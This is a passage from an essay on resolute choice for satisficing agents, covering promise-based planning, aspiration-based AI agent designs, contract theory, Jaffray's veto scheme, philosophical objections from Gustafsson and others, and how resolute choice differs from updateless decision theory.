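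In the coin example, the agent starts with a promise of 10. It can get no more than 9 on tails, so if it promises 9 there, it has to promise 11 on heads. A meets this by itself and B doesn't. An even mixture of A and B is worth 1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × 10 = 11, exactly what the agent promised. If A were worth 11.5, the agent would take A with probability 2/3 instead, since 2/3 × 11.5 + 1/3 × 10 = 11.

The agent has to act on the result of the draw. If it drew again whenever the result was inconvenient, it could end up taking B every time. The rules prevent this because, after drawing A, the agent carries a promise of 12, which B no longer meets.

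If the agent calculates $C(n)$ from what it has promised on the other branches, instead of from what it hopes to get there, the local threshold at $n$ equals the promise at $n$. The naive satisficer follows the same rules but resets its promise to $t$ at every node.

Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, use the same device in a general setting, with dam management as their example. They minimise cost while keeping some final quantity within a limit on average. To do this, they add a variable that can change at each step, but only by amounts that average zero, and require the final quantity to respect the variable's final value in every run. In the coin example, this variable is the promise, which goes from 10 to 11 on heads and from 10 to 9 on tails. A strategy that depends on the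 ordinary state and this variable is time consistent, meaning that the rest of it remains optimal in whatever situation the agent has reached. Their proof assumes that the random events are independent from stage to stage and have finitely many possible values. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) does something similar for limits on risk, and its "risk-to-go" also resolves Haviv's example.

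This makes the loss of separability look less drastic. A resolute satisficer violates separability if only the prizes ahead count as its situation, but not if the promise counts too, because its choice then depends only on its situation. In the earlier example, two agents both face A and B on heads, but the first would have got 9 on tails and the second 10. The first carries a promise of 11, while the second can carry a promise of 10, so only the second may take B. Neither has to remember anything else about tails.

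### Aspiration-based agents

Some AI safety researchers have built agents around such promises, which they call aspirations. They worry that an AI system that maximises a slightly wrong objective may do extreme things to raise it. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects a series of posts on the subject.

The post *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the basic algorithm. The agent tries to make the expected total equal a target, because an agent that only had to reach a minimum could still maximise. It therefore needs to know both the highest and the lowest expected total available from each state.

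The post considers an agent that wants 2.5 apples on average. The agent can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy 3 apples or 6. The agent picks two actions, one with a target at or below 2.5 and one with a target at or above it. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys 3 apples when it gets there, for an average of 2.5.

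Public transport can deliver anything from 2 to 4 apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. An agent that takes it and reaches the market therefore sets its new target a quarter of the way up the range available there, which is 3 to 6. That target is 3.75, and the agent can meet it by buying 6 apples with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. The overall average is then 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The same rule gives a target of 11 on heads in the coin example. The toss can be worth anything from 9.5 to 10.5, and 10 is halfway up that range, just as 11 is halfway between B and A.

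Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once. The agent's target is now a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten apples or oranges in total for no more than €1 each. At each step the agent shifts and shrinks the set so that it fits what is still achievable, and its only memory is the current set. It can wait until it knows which state it has reached before it works out the target there, so it never computes targets for branches that don't happen. If the initial target is achievable, the algorithm is guaranteed to meet it in expectation, and the preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. (The search for suitable reference policies adds a factor that the paper estimates from numerical experiments and doesn't prove.)

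A threshold satisficer is a special case in which the target range runs from $t$ up to the highest achievable value. But the range can shrink as the agent acts, so its upper end may fall below the best value still available. An agent that starts as a satisficer can therefore end up avoiding a maximum that a satisficer would have accepted. When several actions are adequate, the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as having few side effects. Dima and colleagues also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

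An agent can meet a target on average and still cause a disaster. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* notes that an agent could hit any achievable target on average by tossing one weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising throughout. An agent that had to restore the pre-industrial climate might then choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The paper's algorithm avoids this by choosing intermediate actions where it can, but the guarantee of meeting the target on average doesn't by itself rule it out.

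### Promised utility in contract theory

Economists arrived at the same device while working on a different problem. An employer who can't observe how hard someone works has to base rewards on results, and the best contract could depend on the worker's entire record. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, showed that the employer can replace the record with one number, the worker's expected future utility, discounted for delay. This reduces a problem with infinitely many periods to a static one.

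*Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets* (Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2016) surveys the theory that grew out of this idea. Its leading example is a planner who insures people against changes in their needs that only they can observe. The planner keeps track of each person's promised utility, and can discourage people from exaggerating their needs by pairing higher consumption now with a lower promise for later. The promise therefore gives people an incentive, whereas a satisficer's promise serves only as a record.

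One number isn't always enough to carry the plan in these models. If a person's private need today helps to predict their need tomorrow, the planner no longer knows how much a continuation of the contract is worth to them. A lone satisficer doesn't have this problem, since it hides nothing from itself. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* applies the idea to machine learning with "promise-form" policies, which use little memory and are guaranteed to do as well as policies that depend on the full history.

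The planner in this leading example can bind itself at the start. Golosov and colleagues separately treat planners that can't, because the simple versions of the standard arguments fail for them. So the theory explains how to keep track of a promise, but its basic form assumes that the promise will be kept.

### Jaffray's veto scheme

Promises only work if the value of a plan is a probability-weighted average of the values of its branches. Many of the agents McClennen had in mind rank gambles in some other way, so the value of their plans can't be divided among the branches like this. Jaffray looked for a way to implement resolute choice for these agents without comparing every plan, and aimed only for a plan that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens and better in at least one case.

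The procedure assigns positive weights to the possible events and finds the plan with the highest weighted sum. Dynamic programming works here, even though it fails for the agent's real preferences, because the weighted sum is an ordinary expectation. Repeating the search with different weights produces a short list of undominated plans. In Jaffray's 1999 version, the agent's later selves then veto plans on the list, working back from the last choices. At each node, the self finds the best continuation on the list and vetoes every plan whose continuation is worse by more than a fixed amount, which is the most it will give up for the common goal. At the start, the agent picks its favourite among the plans that no later self has vetoed.

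The scheme needs one backward pass per set of weights, plus the passes for the vetoes. In the earlier tree with ten choices and 1,024 plans, five sets of weights would mean settling only fifty choices. A stricter version needs even less computation, because each self keeps only the best continuation for each of its available actions. Considering fewer plans means that the one the agent would like best may not be on the list. The scheme also fails if the selves veto every plan. Jaffray suggests that a longer initial list might help.

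Jaffray also considered a weaker scheme in which each self promises only to choose actions that belong to at least one undominated plan. This stops money pumps, but the agent can still end up with a dominated plan, because each of its choices belongs to some undominated plan but they may not all belong to the same one. Spending a surplus twice is the same kind of mistake. Taking 10 on heads and taking 10 on tails each belong to a good plan, but no good plan includes both.

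A threshold satisficer can work backwards, and avoiding dominated plans wouldn't be enough for it anyway. In the coin example, "A on heads" dominates "B on heads". But if B paid 20 or nothing on a second toss, B would still be worth 10 and "B on heads" would still be worth only 9.5, yet neither plan would dominate the other.

### When the numbers are wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the agent has the right probabilities. A wrong probability does the most damage when the plan relies heavily on one branch to make up for another. Suppose the agent believes that branch $i$ has probability $p_i$, but the true probability is $p_i'$. If each branch delivers exactly its promise, the policy is really worth

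$$t + \sum_i (p_i' - p_i) \times m_i.$$

The differences between the true and the believed probabilities add up to zero, so they have no effect if every branch has the same promise. They matter more the further apart the promises are, and the errors accumulate over a series of chance events.

In the coin example, the promises are 11 and 9. The table below compares an agent that always takes A on heads with one that chooses A or B with equal probability. Both agents believe the coin is fair.

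| True chance of heads | Always A | Even draw | Value needed on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 12.33 (out of reach) |
| 0.4 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.67 |

The even draw has an expected value of exactly 10, so it falls below 10 if heads is any less likely than the agent believes. An agent that doubts its probabilities can start with a higher promise. If it starts at 10.4 and promises 9 on tails, the value after heads has to be 11.8, and the policy stays above 10 as long as the chance of heads is more than about 0.36. A larger margin above 10 leaves less room for B, and with a margin of 0.5 the agent has to take A every time.

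Mistakes about the prizes affect the methods differently. Suppose that on reaching heads the agent finds that A is worth only 10.5. An agent with a table takes A as planned and has no sign that anything is wrong. An agent with a promise of 11 can see that neither option meets it, but the rules don't cover what to do next. If a third option worth 11.2 turned up instead, the promise would let the agent take it, but the table would have no entry for it.

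## Is it rational to keep to a plan one would not choose now?

A stored plan or a promise helps an agent only if the agent acts on it when the time comes. This is easy in the coin example, because a satisficer that gets heads finds A and B equally acceptable and can take A without giving anything up. Many of the agents McClennen had in mind have to pass over something they want more in order to keep to their plan. Philosophers disagree about whether that can be rational. Most of their arguments concern this harder case, and only some apply to a satisficer.

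### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives an example. Someone likes to stream a TV show during their coffee break. When the break starts, they would most like to watch one episode, and they would rather watch none than two, because after two they won't get their work done. After the first episode, they would rather watch another than stop. After the second, they wish they had stopped at one. A sophisticated person foresees this and watches nothing, although at every moment they would rather watch one episode than none.

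McClennen's defence starts from that waste. If the earlier self could count on the later self to stop, both would get one episode, which both prefer to none. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* describes the benefits McClennen sees in coordinating choices over time. The agent saves resources that it values both when it plans and when it acts, since it doesn't have to spend them on a binding device. It also avoids the losses from conflict between its selves. McClennen therefore thinks the agent can defend a good plan from both points of view.

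A person's earlier and later selves don't choose at the same time, which is a problem for the argument that they should cooperate. When the later self chooses, the earlier one has already started the show and can no longer refuse to cooperate. The later self has gained from the arrangement, since there would have been no first episode without it, but can now gain more by watching a second. Thoma argues that the appeal to cooperation fails if a person's preferences over outcomes are the standard for judging their choices, as decision theorists usually assume. If the standard is some more basic desire, the cooperation argument is mostly redundant. The preference for a second episode may misrepresent what the person wants, and that is reason enough to stop.

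A satisficer on heads has no such temptation, so it can benefit its earlier self without losing anything. But it doesn't gain from the plan either, because B would have suited it just as well. McClennen's defence relies on both selves gaining, so it explains only why the earlier self would want the plan and why the later self has no complaint.

### Wise choice

Wlodek Rabinowicz took a position between sophisticated and resolute choice. His *Wise Choice on Dynamic Decision-Making Without Independence* (1997) starts from the worry that agents who violate independence will adopt plans they won't follow, and will be worse off for it. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe his wise chooser as having a kind of "sophisticated resoluteness". Like a sophisticated agent, a wise chooser predicts its later choices before adopting a plan. But it may correctly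 predict that it will keep the plan, because by then it will have a reason to.

Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate this with a choice about fairness. Suppose someone has one thing to give away, and Ruth, Bill and Gina would each like it. She can give it to Ruth or toss a coin between Bill and Gina, in which case the winner benefits slightly less than Ruth would. She prefers to toss the coin because this gives two people an equal chance. If the coin lands heads, Bill is due to get it, but giving it to Ruth would do slightly more good. If she expects to switch to Ruth at that point, there is no point in tossing the coin.

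Bradley and Stefánsson find that conclusion too pessimistic, since people often settle things by tossing a coin and then accept the result. In their view, a chance of getting something can be a benefit in itself. Bill and Gina both received that benefit when the coin was tossed, and switching to Ruth would take it away. This gives the person a reason to give the thing to Bill after heads. She can foresee having that reason, so she can sensibly toss the coin. It is also a reason not to toss again after heads, because Gina would then have had a three-quarters chance overall and Bill only a quarter.

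Bradley and Stefánsson don't think it is rational to keep to every plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportions. Someone who prefers bets with known odds must bet on red or on black, and a green ball wins either way. She plans to bet on black, because the chance of black or green is exactly two-thirds, whereas the chance of red or green could be anything from one-third to one. Before placing the bet, she learns that the ball isn't green. The chance of black is now somewhere between zero and two-thirds, and the chance of red is somewhere between one-third and one. Neither bet has known odds, so she has lost her reason for betting on black. Bradley and Stefánsson say that keeping to the plan would mean refusing to take account of what she has learned, so they give up plan reduction in this case.

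On heads, a satisficer is in some ways closer to the person with the urn. It planned to take A because tails would pay only 9, and it now knows that the coin didn't land tails. If it valued having taken a good enough gamble, as the person with the coin values having been fair, then it would lose something it valued by taking B. But its acceptance rule doesn't include that value. It can still use the predictive half of wise choice, since it can sensibly toss the coin if it can correctly expect to take A.

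### Acting against one's own preference

In a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues against resolute choice. He identifies six accounts of how an agent manages to keep its plan and argues against all of them. His main example is a person with circular preferences, who prefers the opera to the ballet, the ballet to the theatre, and the theatre to the opera, and who has a ticket to the opera. A trader offers to go away for a small fee. If the person refuses, the trader offers to swap the opera ticket for a ballet ticket, and if they refuse that too, for a theatre ticket.

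A sophisticated person works backwards from the last offer. They would accept the theatre ticket then, so the offer before it is in effect a choice between the ballet and the theatre, and they would take the ballet. Refusing to pay the fee therefore leads to the ballet. They would rather have the opera and lose a little money, so they pay for a ticket they already had. A resolute person refuses all three offers and keeps the opera ticket for free. But this means turning down the theatre at the end, although they prefer it to the opera.

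On the Counter-Preferential Approach, a person who prefers the theatre sticks to their plan and keeps the opera ticket anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because the description of the outcomes should already include everything the person cares about. If they prefer the theatre all things considered, no consideration is left that could favour the opera.

David Gauthier, a moral philosopher, has the best reply. In a 1994 paper that Thoma discusses, he proposed judging ways of deliberating instead of single choices. An action is then rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it, even if another action would better serve the agent's preferences at that moment. People who keep their plans get to watch one episode, while people who always follow their current preference get none, so on this view it is rational to stop after one. According to Gustafsson, Gauthier later defended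 keeping a plan if the agent prefers this to what it would have faced without adopting the plan. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is no longer relevant once the person has watched the first episode, because the alternative to stopping is then a second episode, which they prefer.

Gustafsson seems right to me about this if the only question is what the person should do now. But Gauthier was asking what sort of deliberator it is advantageous to be, and one can accept his answer while doubting that it settles what the person should do now.

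A threshold satisficer needs neither side's argument. The four cases in the first section showed that only a switch between options the satisficer finds equally good can bring a plan below the threshold. If it strictly prefers to depart from the plan, departing raises the value of its whole policy. In the earlier example, where the plan pays 8 on heads and an option worth 10 is also available, a satisficer that took the 8 would be acting against its preference and making its policy worse. A satisficer never has to act against its preferences to reach its threshold unless somebody sets the prize on tails by predicting what it would do on heads.

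### Changing preferences or removing options

On the Revision Approach, adopting a plan changes what the agent wants. After deciding to refuse all three offers, the person prefers the opera to everything the trader offers, so refusing is easy. Gustafsson objects that a person who has to change their preferences to escape exploitation comes close to admitting that the original ones were irrational. As he puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".

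He also argues that revising one's preferences is an extra option that the original problem didn't contain. Since the person can refuse the first offer with or without revising, both options belong in the decision tree, and one can then attach a penalty to revising. If the penalty is large enough, revising is no longer worthwhile and the person is back in the original predicament.

A defender could say that people often have no settled preference until they face a choice, so they aren't revising anything when they form one. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one were to compare them, so someone can have a preference between two options before comparing them.

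On the Constraint Approach, an agent that has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of what people can do, because people can still break their plans, even if they won't. Here too he sees an additional option, binding oneself, which can have a price when it is available. Odysseus, for example, could choose to sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied.

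A satisficer that expects to choose B if the coin lands heads might pay to have B removed from the menu, just as it might pay the trader in the earlier money pump to go away. If the fee is too high, it refuses and still faces the original choice if the coin lands heads.

The satisficer can still take A without acting against any preference, whereas the person with the opera ticket would act against theirs by refusing the theatre. So the satisficer doesn't need to revise its preferences, and Gustafsson's suspicion of agents that must revise theirs does not apply to it.

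### Caring about the plan itself

An agent might also keep its plan because it cares about keeping plans. On the Second-Order Approach, its preferences among tickets stay the same, but it also has a higher-level preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson says that this preference belongs among the agent's overall preferences, which are what the axioms are about. This leads to the Fine-Grained Approach, in which the outcomes themselves include the agent's history. The person then chooses between the opera with the plan kept and the theatre with the plan broken, and prefers the first.

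Gustafsson asks why agents would care that they once adopted a plan. Whatever reasons they had for adopting it no longer apply, and having adopted it isn't itself a reason to keep it. He makes the same objection to a preference for not being money-pumped. Once the chance to keep something for free has gone, it is a sunk cost, and it would be odd to turn down a better option now just because a still better one was available earlier.

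Machina's best-known example seems to show that the past can matter to what one should choose now. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although nothing about the children has changed. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Bradley and Stefánsson don't think it matters much whether one describes the outcomes in this finer way or lets the past count directly, because the mother honours the coin either way. It is still disputed whether merely having made a plan can matter when, unlike a fair toss, the plan benefited nobody.

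A mild preference for keeping plans is not generally enough to make a satisficer keep them. A small bonus for A, the planned option, changes nothing because A was already acceptable. A penalty on B works if it pushes B below the threshold of 10, and any penalty does this when B is worth exactly 10. If B were worth 10.8, however, the plan to take B would be worth 9.9 and fall below the threshold, but the satisficer would need a penalty of more than 0.8 to reject B on heads. To rule out every option worth less than the promised 11, the penalty must be at least 1, which is the gap between the promised value and the threshold.

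Resolute conditioning is a more systematic way to build such preferences. In *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) consider an investor who will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after learning who has won a presidential election. She ranks her possible plans beforehand. If a Republican wins, she prefers whichever option makes the better overall plan, given what she would have done after a Democratic win. An agent that forms its later preferences this way always wants to follow a plan that was best at the start, so it does not act against its preferences by following that plan.

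The converse isn't guaranteed, because an agent might be content to follow a plan that wasn't the best one. Grant and colleagues prove that this is impossible if and only if the agent's original preferences are decomposable. Decomposability means that if neither of two changes to a plan, one for each possible result, would improve it alone, making both wouldn't improve it.

For a take-the-best satisficer, two changes to a plan that are not improvements separately are not an improvement together. If its plan reaches the threshold, it regards nothing as an improvement. If the plan falls short, it ranks alternatives by expected value, and two changes that each fail to raise the expected value can't raise it together. This doesn't hold for a take-anything satisficer. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the agent can choose between 14 and 5 whichever way a fair coin lands. The plan to take 5 both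 times is worth 5. Changing one choice raises that to 9.5, which is still below the threshold, so the agent sees no improvement. Changing both would raise it to 14. A take-anything satisficer with resolute preferences can therefore keep to a plan worth half its threshold.

Resolute conditioning gives the take-the-best satisficer a strict preference for A on heads by letting the 9 on tails count after the coin has landed heads, as Machina's approach does. Gustafsson would ask why the agent cares about that 9. Grant and colleagues, who are concerned with how such preferences work, don't try to answer him.

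### What is an option worth halfway through a plan?

If the rest of the decision tree affects an agent's later preferences, it isn't obvious how much any single option is worth. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, illustrates this with a coin toss that decides which options a person gets. On heads, they can choose a 50% chance of $112, a 50% chance of $100, or a sure $40. On tails, they can choose only between the last two. He scores the plans with a formula that psychologists fitted to people's actual choices. The formula gives extra weight to certainty.

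| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $112 gamble | $100 gamble | 26.0 |
| sure $40 | sure $40 | 25.7 |
| $112 gamble | sure $40 | 25.6 |
| $100 gamble | $100 gamble | 24.2 |
| $100 gamble | sure $40 | 23.9 |
| sure $40 | $100 gamble | 23.9 |

The resolute person takes the $112 gamble on heads. To infer how the person ranks the other two options on heads, economists usually hold fixed what the best plan would have done on tails, which is to take the $100 gamble. The $100 gamble on heads then scores 24.2 and the sure $40 scores 23.9, so the person seems to prefer the gamble. But if the $112 gamble had not been available, the best plan would have been to take the $40 on both heads and tails, and the person would have done so. With the usual method, then, how the $40 ranks against the $100 gamble depends on whether the $112 gamble is available.

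Wakker regards this as a serious fault, because one can't infer preferences from choices unless each option has a worth of its own. He proposes scoring each option by the best plan that contains it. The $112 gamble then gets 26.0, the sure $40 gets 25.7 and the $100 gamble gets 24.2. This ranking matches what a resolute person would choose from any menu after the coin lands heads. The drawback is that an option's worth depends on decisions the person would have made if the coin had landed tails. Wakker accepts that some readers will find this hard to believe, but asks them to blame resolute choice rather than his method.

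Both problems carry over to satisficers. The earlier agent has a threshold of 11 and can choose between 12 and 10 whichever way the coin lands. If it plans to take 12 on heads and 10 on tails, its plan is worth exactly 11. With the 10 on tails held fixed, taking 10 on heads is unacceptable because it would lower the plan's value to 10. But if 12 were unavailable on heads, the only plan that reached 11 would take 10 on heads and 12 on tails, so taking 10 on heads would become acceptable.

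Wakker's own method avoids this, but it permits too much for a satisficer. The best plan that takes 10 on heads is worth 11, and so is the best plan that takes 10 on tails. The method therefore permits each choice, and an agent that made both would again be using the same surplus to justify both. The method works for a maximiser with a single best plan, but a satisficer usually has several acceptable plans and has to remember which one it is following.

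Piper argues that McClennen's description of resolute agents in terms of commitment, regulation and coordination presupposes two simpler notions, evaluation and memory. To carry out a commitment, an agent must judge the earlier plan to be better than what it is now inclined to do, and keep applying that judgement over time. It must also remember how its current options compare with one it no longer faces. Piper claims that these abilities are enough, so resolute choice requires reason but no special act of will. Piper also holds that resolute choice can be justified even when it doesn't maximise utility. McClennen resisted this conclusion because he wanted to base resolute choice on its practical benefits.

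The satisficer fits this account only in part. On heads it can't judge A to be better than B, because its rule ranks them equally. But it can remember that the plan containing A reached the threshold and the plan containing B didn't, and so follow the first plan even though it sees nothing wrong with B.

### Breaking ties in favour of the plan

The last of Gustafsson's six accounts, the Conservative Approach, nearly describes the resolute satisficer. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do something else. Gustafsson cites Rabinowicz for this idea, but finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz thinks departing from the plan would be irrational, or only that it is rational to expect to follow it.

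The Conservative Approach can help agents with gaps in their preferences, though not the person with the opera ticket, who prefers the theatre. Suppose someone has a holiday booked in Rome. They don't prefer Rome to Oslo or Oslo to Rome, but they don't regard the two as equally good either, and they would still have no preference if the Oslo hotel were slightly worse. They plan to keep Rome and turn down a swap for Oslo, and are then offered Oslo with the worse hotel. If they accept, they end up with something worse than what they turned down. A conservative agent keeps Rome because it doesn't prefer the new offer to Rome.

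Gustafsson agrees that nobody is acting against their preferences here, so he drops that objection. But he can't see what would be irrational about accepting the new offer. At the outset, the person had no preference for Rome over Oslo with the worse hotel. They presumably ruled out the worse hotel only because Oslo with the better hotel was available, and it no longer is.

His argument applies to the coin example with one change. The satisficer had a preference at the start, since it accepted the plan with A and rejected the plan with B. But it rejected the plan with B because of the 9 on tails, which is no longer possible once the coin lands heads. A critic can therefore say that nothing is wrong with taking B at that point.

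The satisficer can agree, because it only needs A to be permissible, and A is permissible even though B is too. Gustafsson says that the Conservative Approach conflicts with separability only if following the approach is made a requirement of rationality. He defines separability in terms of which options are rational, and if the coin lands heads, both A and B are rational, whatever would have happened on tails. A resolute satisficer chooses between them by looking at its plan. Other satisficers choose in some other way, and they have no better reason for their choice.

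A satisficer that uses its plan only to break ties also avoids a dilemma that critics raise against resolute choice. In a 2026 comment on Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that it didn't address the arguments against resolute choice, particularly Gustafsson's. An agent that keeps a plan it would now rather abandon acts against its preferences, which seems irrational. If it has instead changed its preferences to fit the plan, that doesn't defend the preferences it started with. Kendiukhov replied that some agents have preferences about the whole course of events, and that these preferences don't change along the way. That is a version of the Fine-Grained Approach, and it raises the question of why an agent should care about parts of the course that can no longer happen. The tie-breaking satisficer doesn't have to answer this question, because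 it neither acts against a preference nor acquires a new one.

A critic can still rightly object that two resolute satisficers with the same options ahead of them may choose differently because of what they would have received had the coin landed tails. History affects what they do, even if it doesn't affect what they may rationally do. Hammond's derivation of independence uses separability as a condition on behaviour, so the resolute satisficer violates separability in that sense. Describing the role of history as a tie-break makes the violation less serious for the agent but doesn't remove it.

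Satisficers that aren't resolute raise another problem. One of Gustafsson's principles is that if a series of choices violates a requirement of rationality, at least one of the choices must be irrational. The naive satisficer turns down a sure 10, tosses the coin and takes B on heads. Its rule permits tossing as part of a plan to take A, and permits taking B on heads. If neither choice is irrational, the principle implies that the series isn't either. Someone who finds the series irrational must then reject the principle, call one of the choices irrational, or blame the preferences. Gustafsson usually blames the preferences.

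I think the satisficer's defender should admit that the series was permissible. The tie-breaking reply shows that a resolute satisficer does nothing irrational, but it gives no reason to call an irresolute one irrational, even though the irresolute one's policy falls short of its own threshold. The resolute satisficer is preferable simply because it gets 10.5.

### Thornley's Caprice Rule

Thornley has himself defended a policy that depends on past choices, the Caprice Rule, for agents with gaps in their preferences. Such agents violate completeness, the axiom that an agent can always either rank two options or regard them as equally good. The rule forbids them to choose any option they rank below one they turned down earlier. In the holiday example, the person has turned down Oslo with the better hotel, so the rule forbids Oslo with the worse one. To follow the rule, the person has to remember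 which offers they refused but doesn't need a plan.

In comments on an online forum, Gustafsson rejects a policy of this sort as another form of the Conservative Approach. He objects that even an agent that forgets nothing has no reason to rule out the second offer when it comes, since the option that made it look bad is gone. He doesn't think the wish to avoid money pumps is enough to support the policy, because an agent could avoid them by having complete preferences. He also sees no reason why giving up separability should be easier for an artificial agent than for anyone else.

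With both a preferential gap and a satisficer's indifference, making one option slightly better or worse doesn't settle the choice. But someone with a gap between a trip to Oslo and a trip elsewhere still prefers a better hotel in Oslo to a worse one, and the Caprice Rule can enforce that ranking. A satisficer with a threshold of 10 is indifferent even between options worth 12 and 11.9. It never ranks one acceptable option below another, so the rule has no ranking to enforce among them.

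For this reason the Caprice Rule wouldn't repair a satisficer. Suppose the satisficer turns down a sure 10, tosses the coin and gets heads. The rule allows it to take B, because B is worth the same 10 it turned down. Even if it had turned down a sure 12, the rule would allow B, because the satisficer doesn't rank 10 below 12. Its plan fails because of an average over heads and tails, which isn't in any list of refused offers, so the satisficer has to remember the plan or its promised value of 11.

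## How does resolute choice differ from updateless decision theory?

An agent can only carry out a plan it has made. Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 10 wakes up to find that a coin has already landed heads, that it can take 12 or 10, and that tails would have paid 9. It had no chance to plan, so resolute choice doesn't constrain it, and it may take the 10. Updateless decision theory (UDT) does cover this case, because a UDT agent acts on the policy that looks best from a standpoint before it learned anything, even if it never considered that policy at the time. The two ideas are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choice when the agent did plan ahead.

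### Dai's proposal

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks LessWrong readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. If S returned Y on this input instead of Z, every program that runs S or equivalent code on X would receive Y. The physical universe counts as one such program. The algorithm returns the output with the highest expected utility across the programs it cares about. It can't work out every logical consequence of an output, so Dai assumes a subroutine that assigns probabilities to these consequences and leaves its design as an open problem.

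In most decision procedures, the agent updates by setting the probability of everything its observation rules out to zero and rescaling the rest. Dai's algorithm has no such step. It can skip programs that never give it X and don't depend on its output, because they don't affect the comparison. But if its output on X affects a program in which X never occurs, that program keeps its full weight.

An updateless agent can still use what it observes. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and an algorithm must give the probability of red before each draw. Its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score is to report the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would report the same numbers.

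Dai later found that this version, now called UDT 1.0, is flawed because it picks an output only for the input it has received. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. UDT 1.0 takes the $10 under some assumptions about what its simulated self will choose. UDT 1.1 chooses one complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and it takes the $20 because the best mapping is "$20 either way".

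McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states UDT 1.1 formally. Before using its input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It then returns the output that the best mapping assigns to its input. McAllister adds that an algorithm that remembers the best mapping needs no further calculation. Such an agent behaves much like a resolute agent with a stored table, except that it could discard the table and recompute it.

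### An earlier plan and an earlier standpoint

According to Kendiukhov, resoluteness concerns how an agent relates to a plan it has already made, while updatelessness concerns the point of view from which the agent sets up the problem of choosing a policy. An agent can therefore have either property without the other, or have both by choosing its policy from an earlier standpoint and then carrying it out resolutely.

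Counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in March 2009, shows why it matters whether anyone made a plan. Omega, a reliable predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. *Counterfactual Mugging* calculates that a policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if you refused to pay. But in Nesov's story you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you couldn't have made such a contract.

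A resolute agent in this position has no plan to keep, but an updateless agent pays, because it acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make. An updateless agent therefore doesn't need to foresee every situation. However, we can't always explain its behaviour as simply as a resolute agent's, by saying that it is doing what it decided to do, because it may be following a decision that nobody made.

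The agents can also judge policies from different moments. A resolute agent uses the beliefs it had when it planned, which may include things it had already learned. Suppose that, in the coin example, the prize on tails is equally likely to be 9 or 11, and the satisficer learns before the toss that it is 9. A resolute satisficer that plans at that point must plan to take A on heads, because B would give only 9.5, which is below the threshold. An updateless satisficer judges its policy from before it learned the prize, when tails was worth 10 on average. Always taking B on heads was then worth exactly 10, which meets the threshold, so the updateless satisficer may take B even though it knows that tails would have paid 9.

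It isn't obvious how early the updateless standpoint should be. One commenter on Dai's post moved it back to the agent's designer. On receiving X, the algorithm would work out what its creator, given enough time and computing power, would have written for X in a giant lookup table, and return that entry. The table would then depend on the designer's information, so it could be a poor one if the designer had poor information about tails.

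### A satisficer that works out its policy again

UDT as usually stated also maximises expected utility, and *Updateless Decision Theory* ranks policies this way. Dai was less committed to this and called maximising expected utility under mathematical uncertainty "a temporary placeholder".

A maximiser usually does not need to remember its plan. If one policy is best, the agent will identify the same policy whenever it looks for the best one, whether the coin has landed heads or tails. A satisficer often has several acceptable policies and may settle on a different one each time it chooses.

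Suppose a fair coin leads to two branches, each offering a choice between 12 and 8, and the threshold is 10. There are four policies:

| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

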